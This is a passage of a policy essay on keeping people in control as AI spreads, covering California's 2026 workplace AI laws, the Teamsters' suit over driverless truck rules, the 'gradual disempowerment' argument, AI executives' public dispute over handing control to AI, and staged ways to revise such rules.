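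Control may also shift before anyone introduces AI. Fernandez Macias (2026), in a paper for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides work into carrying out specified operations and exercising agency, which includes interpreting situations, judging and adapting. He argues that machines can replace only the operations, so employers can automate a job only after removing the agency from it. His example is Taylorism, the management method that broke factory work into fixed steps, often before machines took it over. He thinks a few people could conceivably end up holding all the agency, and would prefer to treat AI as a public good that extends individual workers' abilities.

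He claims that AI has no real agency because it cannot refuse and resist as workers can. An employer may not care if the agent handles unfamiliar cases well enough. The argument about timing is more useful. The bank employees in the earlier interviews, who could hardly record why a customer had gone bankrupt, had already lost much of their discretion. A union that starts bargaining only when the employer proposes full automation may find that its members have little control left to defend.

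### California's union campaign

Californian unions chose to pursue legislation rather than bargain with one employer at a time. According to *California Unions Lobby for Workplace AI Rules* (Oxford, 2026), their campaign arose from concern that AI would eliminate jobs and give employers the upper hand in hiring, firing and measuring performance. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state's union federation, used Governor Newsom's expected run for president to pressure him. In *Union leaders have a message for Newsom* (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), she doubted that members would campaign for someone who ignored "the very things that are taking away their jobs".

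Newsom signed many of the bills in September 2026. The table covers eight AI laws from the California Federation of Labor Unions' list (2026), which also includes AB 1776, a measure on corporate monopolies. The last column is an interpretation.

| Law | What it does | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Requires human involvement when employers use AI to discipline or fire people | Accountability |
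| SB 951 | Gives workers more information about layoffs caused by AI and orders a study of its effect on jobs | Employment |
| AB 1331 | Bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Privacy |
| AB 1883 | Bans surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects neural data | Privacy |
| AB 1979 | Keeps licensed professionals as the decision-makers in clinical practice | Safety and accountability, also employment |
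| SB 928 | Prohibits replacing California State University faculty with AI | Employment |
| AB 2148 | Requires public school employees and contractors to be people | Employment, perhaps also children's contact with adults |
| AB 1609 | Makes businesses provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request | Customers' access to a person, also employment |

Two thought experiments help separate the motives for a rule. If people would still want the rule even if the AI never made a mistake, it isn't only about safety. If the case for the rule would disappear once every displaced worker received full compensation, it was about employment. The case for SB 928 would remain if AI made no mistakes, but it might not if displaced workers were fully compensated, unless students value being taught by a person. AB 1979 would lose much of its safety purpose if clinical AI were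 perfect, but a patient might still want a licensed professional who is accountable for the treatment.

AB 1609 gives customers a right to a person on request, so it will cost businesses less if chatbots solve nearly every problem and few customers ask for one. SB 928 reserves teaching jobs for people whatever students want, so it costs the university more as AI teaching gets better and cheaper. A right to a person on request therefore adjusts to some extent as AI improves, while only legislators can open a reserved job to AI.

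Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim. A lecturer whose career ends at fifty loses a lot so that each taxpayer can save a little. But if supporters defend a rule meant to protect jobs as a safety rule, evidence about safety will never settle the argument, because safety isn't their real reason.

Legislators can also help unions bargain over the level of human control instead of setting it themselves. Bloomberg Government's *New California AI Bills Put Labor Union Notice Duties in Focus* describes a proposal, AB 2656, that would require public agencies to give unions advance notice of their use of AI. A police department and a library could then agree on different arrangements with their unions. The proposal would not help workers without a union or give members of the public a say in these arrangements.

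### A person in the truck

Driverless trucks raise the same questions with more at stake. California used to ban tests of autonomous vehicles heavier than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) on public roads. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state lifted the ban on 28 April 2026 and had issued its first permits, to Aurora Innovation and Kodiak AI, by 17 August. A safety driver must be behind the wheel during these tests. But the regulations also let companies apply to test and deploy trucks with nobody driving, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

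The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, asked a court on 5 August to repeal the regulations. Popa describes the case as procedural. The union argues that the state's motor vehicle department avoided its duty to study and publish the economic impact, and didn't properly weigh the risk to other road users. The case was pending in mid-August.

The industry argues that driverless trucks will save lives and ease a shortage of drivers, while critics expect danger and lost jobs. States are acting without federal regulations (*Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, 2026, reports both the dispute and the states' response). *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) puts the number of jobs at risk at about 400,000, twice the figure in the headline of Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless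 Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026).

A safety driver makes sense while a self-driving truck is unproven, though the fatal Uber crash showed that a person who only watches may not react in time. Police can also question the driver after a crash, but this helps with accountability only if she could have prevented the crash. If the truck became safer without her, the main reason left to keep her aboard would be to preserve her job.

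Requiring a driver in a truck that doesn't need her would be an expensive way to protect her. If she costs $90,000 a year, keeping her for ten years would cost $900,000, while three years of full pay, to give her time to retrain, would cost $270,000. The union could still sensibly prefer the driver rule, because a legislature can cancel the payments in a bad budget year, while drivers keep their pay under the rule until somebody repeals it. The promise of payments would be more credible if trucking companies had to put the money into a fund before they removed any drivers.

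### Should rules loosen as AI improves?

People who want rules to loosen as evidence accumulates argue that waiting does harm. Suppose trucks with human drivers kill 100 people a year on certain routes, and driverless trucks would kill 80. Each year of delay would then mean 20 more deaths. Nobody knows in advance who those 20 people will be, so they can't organize as workers do through a union.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticise people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. But they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and think institutions are an important source of stability.

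Kapoor and colleagues ask how the obstacle itself could change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years, so they ask whether testing could become faster without becoming less safe. A bank taking the same approach would ask what it needs, such as better records or quicker appeals, before it can stop reviewing certain loans. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. Evidence that an agent reads payslips perfectly is therefore a poor reason to let it negotiate with a struggling business.

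Opponents of loosening the rules worry about what happens afterward. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people's interests only because they needed people to take part. They warn that as AI takes over people's work and decisions, competition will displace anyone who insists on keeping humans involved. Companies that profit from the change can then use their money to influence politics and culture, making the change harder to stop. People could permanently lose their influence over society even if no AI system tried to seize power.

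This could happen on a small scale in lending. One bank stops reviewing difficult loans and offers lower rates, its rivals follow to keep their customers, and their analysts find other work. When the losses appear two years later, a bank that wants to restore reviews has to charge more than its rivals and can find few analysts to hire. A rule covering every lender could prevent this, although foreign or unregulated lenders might escape it.

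The argument that AI will take over from people is theoretical, and how quickly this might happen is uncertain. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, rejects the industry's "silent consensus" that it is inevitable. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says that people who believe this would have expected AI this capable to have caused far more unemployment by now. But he admits that he could be wrong if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors.

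Restrictions can be hard to reverse too, because the people they benefit organise to keep them. American railways kept employing firemen, who had fed the boilers of steam engines, for decades after switching to diesel locomotives. Some rules that keep a person involved also fail to protect human influence. Employing many analysts to sign files they haven't read would give people hardly any more power than full automation would. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, control over lending rules, budgets and the decision to replace an agent matters far more.

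### The dispute among AI company leaders

In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about handing much more control to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, give authority to superintelligent systems. In their view, if AI proves better than people at tasks such as curing diseases and preventing disasters, keeping those tasks under human control would be unreasonable and perhaps wrong. Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

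Meta's top AI leader, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied on 25 November that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Even for tasks, he would consider slowing or stopping some uses, for example if they threatened severe job disruption or let AI develop its successors without adequate human supervision. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting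 on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its original report. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

The companies' stated positions are closer than the argument makes them seem. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman write that they want to continue building smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. All these companies sell, or hope to sell, AI that does people's work. The actions they let their products take without approval are better evidence of their views than their leaders' statements about free will.

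Amodei's distinction is useful but hard to apply when many small tasks add up. A bank that lets an agent decide ordinary loans has handed over a task. If a hundred banks use the same agent and it consistently rates seasonal workers lower, the agent effectively sets part of the country's credit policy, although no legislature or bank chose it. Each bank sees only its own loans, so somebody has to look at the combined effect.

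### How to revise a rule

Legislators and employers can change a rule in stages without first settling the whole dispute. The evidence they need depends on the reason for the rule.

| Reason for keeping a person | What would justify loosening the rule |
|---|---|
| Safety | Low error or accident rates, including for rare and severe cases |
| Accountability | Proof that somebody can explain, reverse and compensate for decisions without taking part in each one |
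| Employment | Comparable jobs or agreed compensation for the workers affected |
| Principle | A change of mind among the people affected, however well the AI performs |

A *review date* obliges somebody to reconsider a rule at a fixed time. A *sunset clause* makes the rule expire unless legislators renew it, so whoever wants to keep the rule has to justify renewing it. For example, supporters of a requirement for human drivers would have to justify extending it, while companies would have to justify extending a permission for driverless trucks.

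The sensible default is the one whose mistakes are easier to undo. A rule requiring human review of small loans can expire, since a bank can correct most errors and bring the reviews back. A permission that would lead an industry to dismiss all its trained staff should expire unless the results are good. But companies won't invest much in automated trucks they may have to stop using in two years, so legislators should state the conditions for renewal in advance.

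Trial periods produce evidence while the old arrangement still exists. The people running a trial should decide beforehand what result would count as failure, as the researchers in the Swedish breast-cancer trial did, because people will be tempted to change the standard afterwards. They also need a comparison group and enough trained staff to return to the old arrangement if the trial fails.

An *evidence threshold* is the result that would change the rule. In the earlier example, reviewing a loan is worthwhile when the agent's error rate is above about 2.5%. Suppose specialists carefully check 100 random loans and find one error. The observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 4.7% at the 95% confidence level, so the bank should continue its reviews. If they check 500 and find five errors, the observed rate is still 1%, but the upper limit falls to 2.1%, so the bank can stop.

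Thresholds are much harder to set for rare disasters. If trucks with human drivers have 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a company would need 200 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that driverless trucks do better. Ten trucks that each covered 100,000 miles a year would take 200 years to drive that far, so a state that demanded this proof before allowing more trucks would in effect ban them.

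The state could instead count more frequent events, such as crashes that cause injuries. If these are thirty times as common, the company needs about 6.7 million miles without one, which 100 trucks could cover in eight months. The state could then allow more trucks in stages as the evidence about deaths accumulated. But software that rarely causes minor injuries might still fail badly in an unusual situation, and a major update makes the earlier miles less informative. The companies also own the data and profit from a good result, so the state needs its own access to the records.

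The rule should include conditions for returning control to people as well as for removing it. For example, a state could automatically require safety drivers again if the injury crash rate for self-driving trucks rose above the rate for human-driven trucks. This works only if drivers are still available, so the state could make each company keep enough licensed drivers under contract to staff a fifth of its trucks within a month. If safety drivers were required again, the company would have to park the rest of its trucks until it had hired more drivers.
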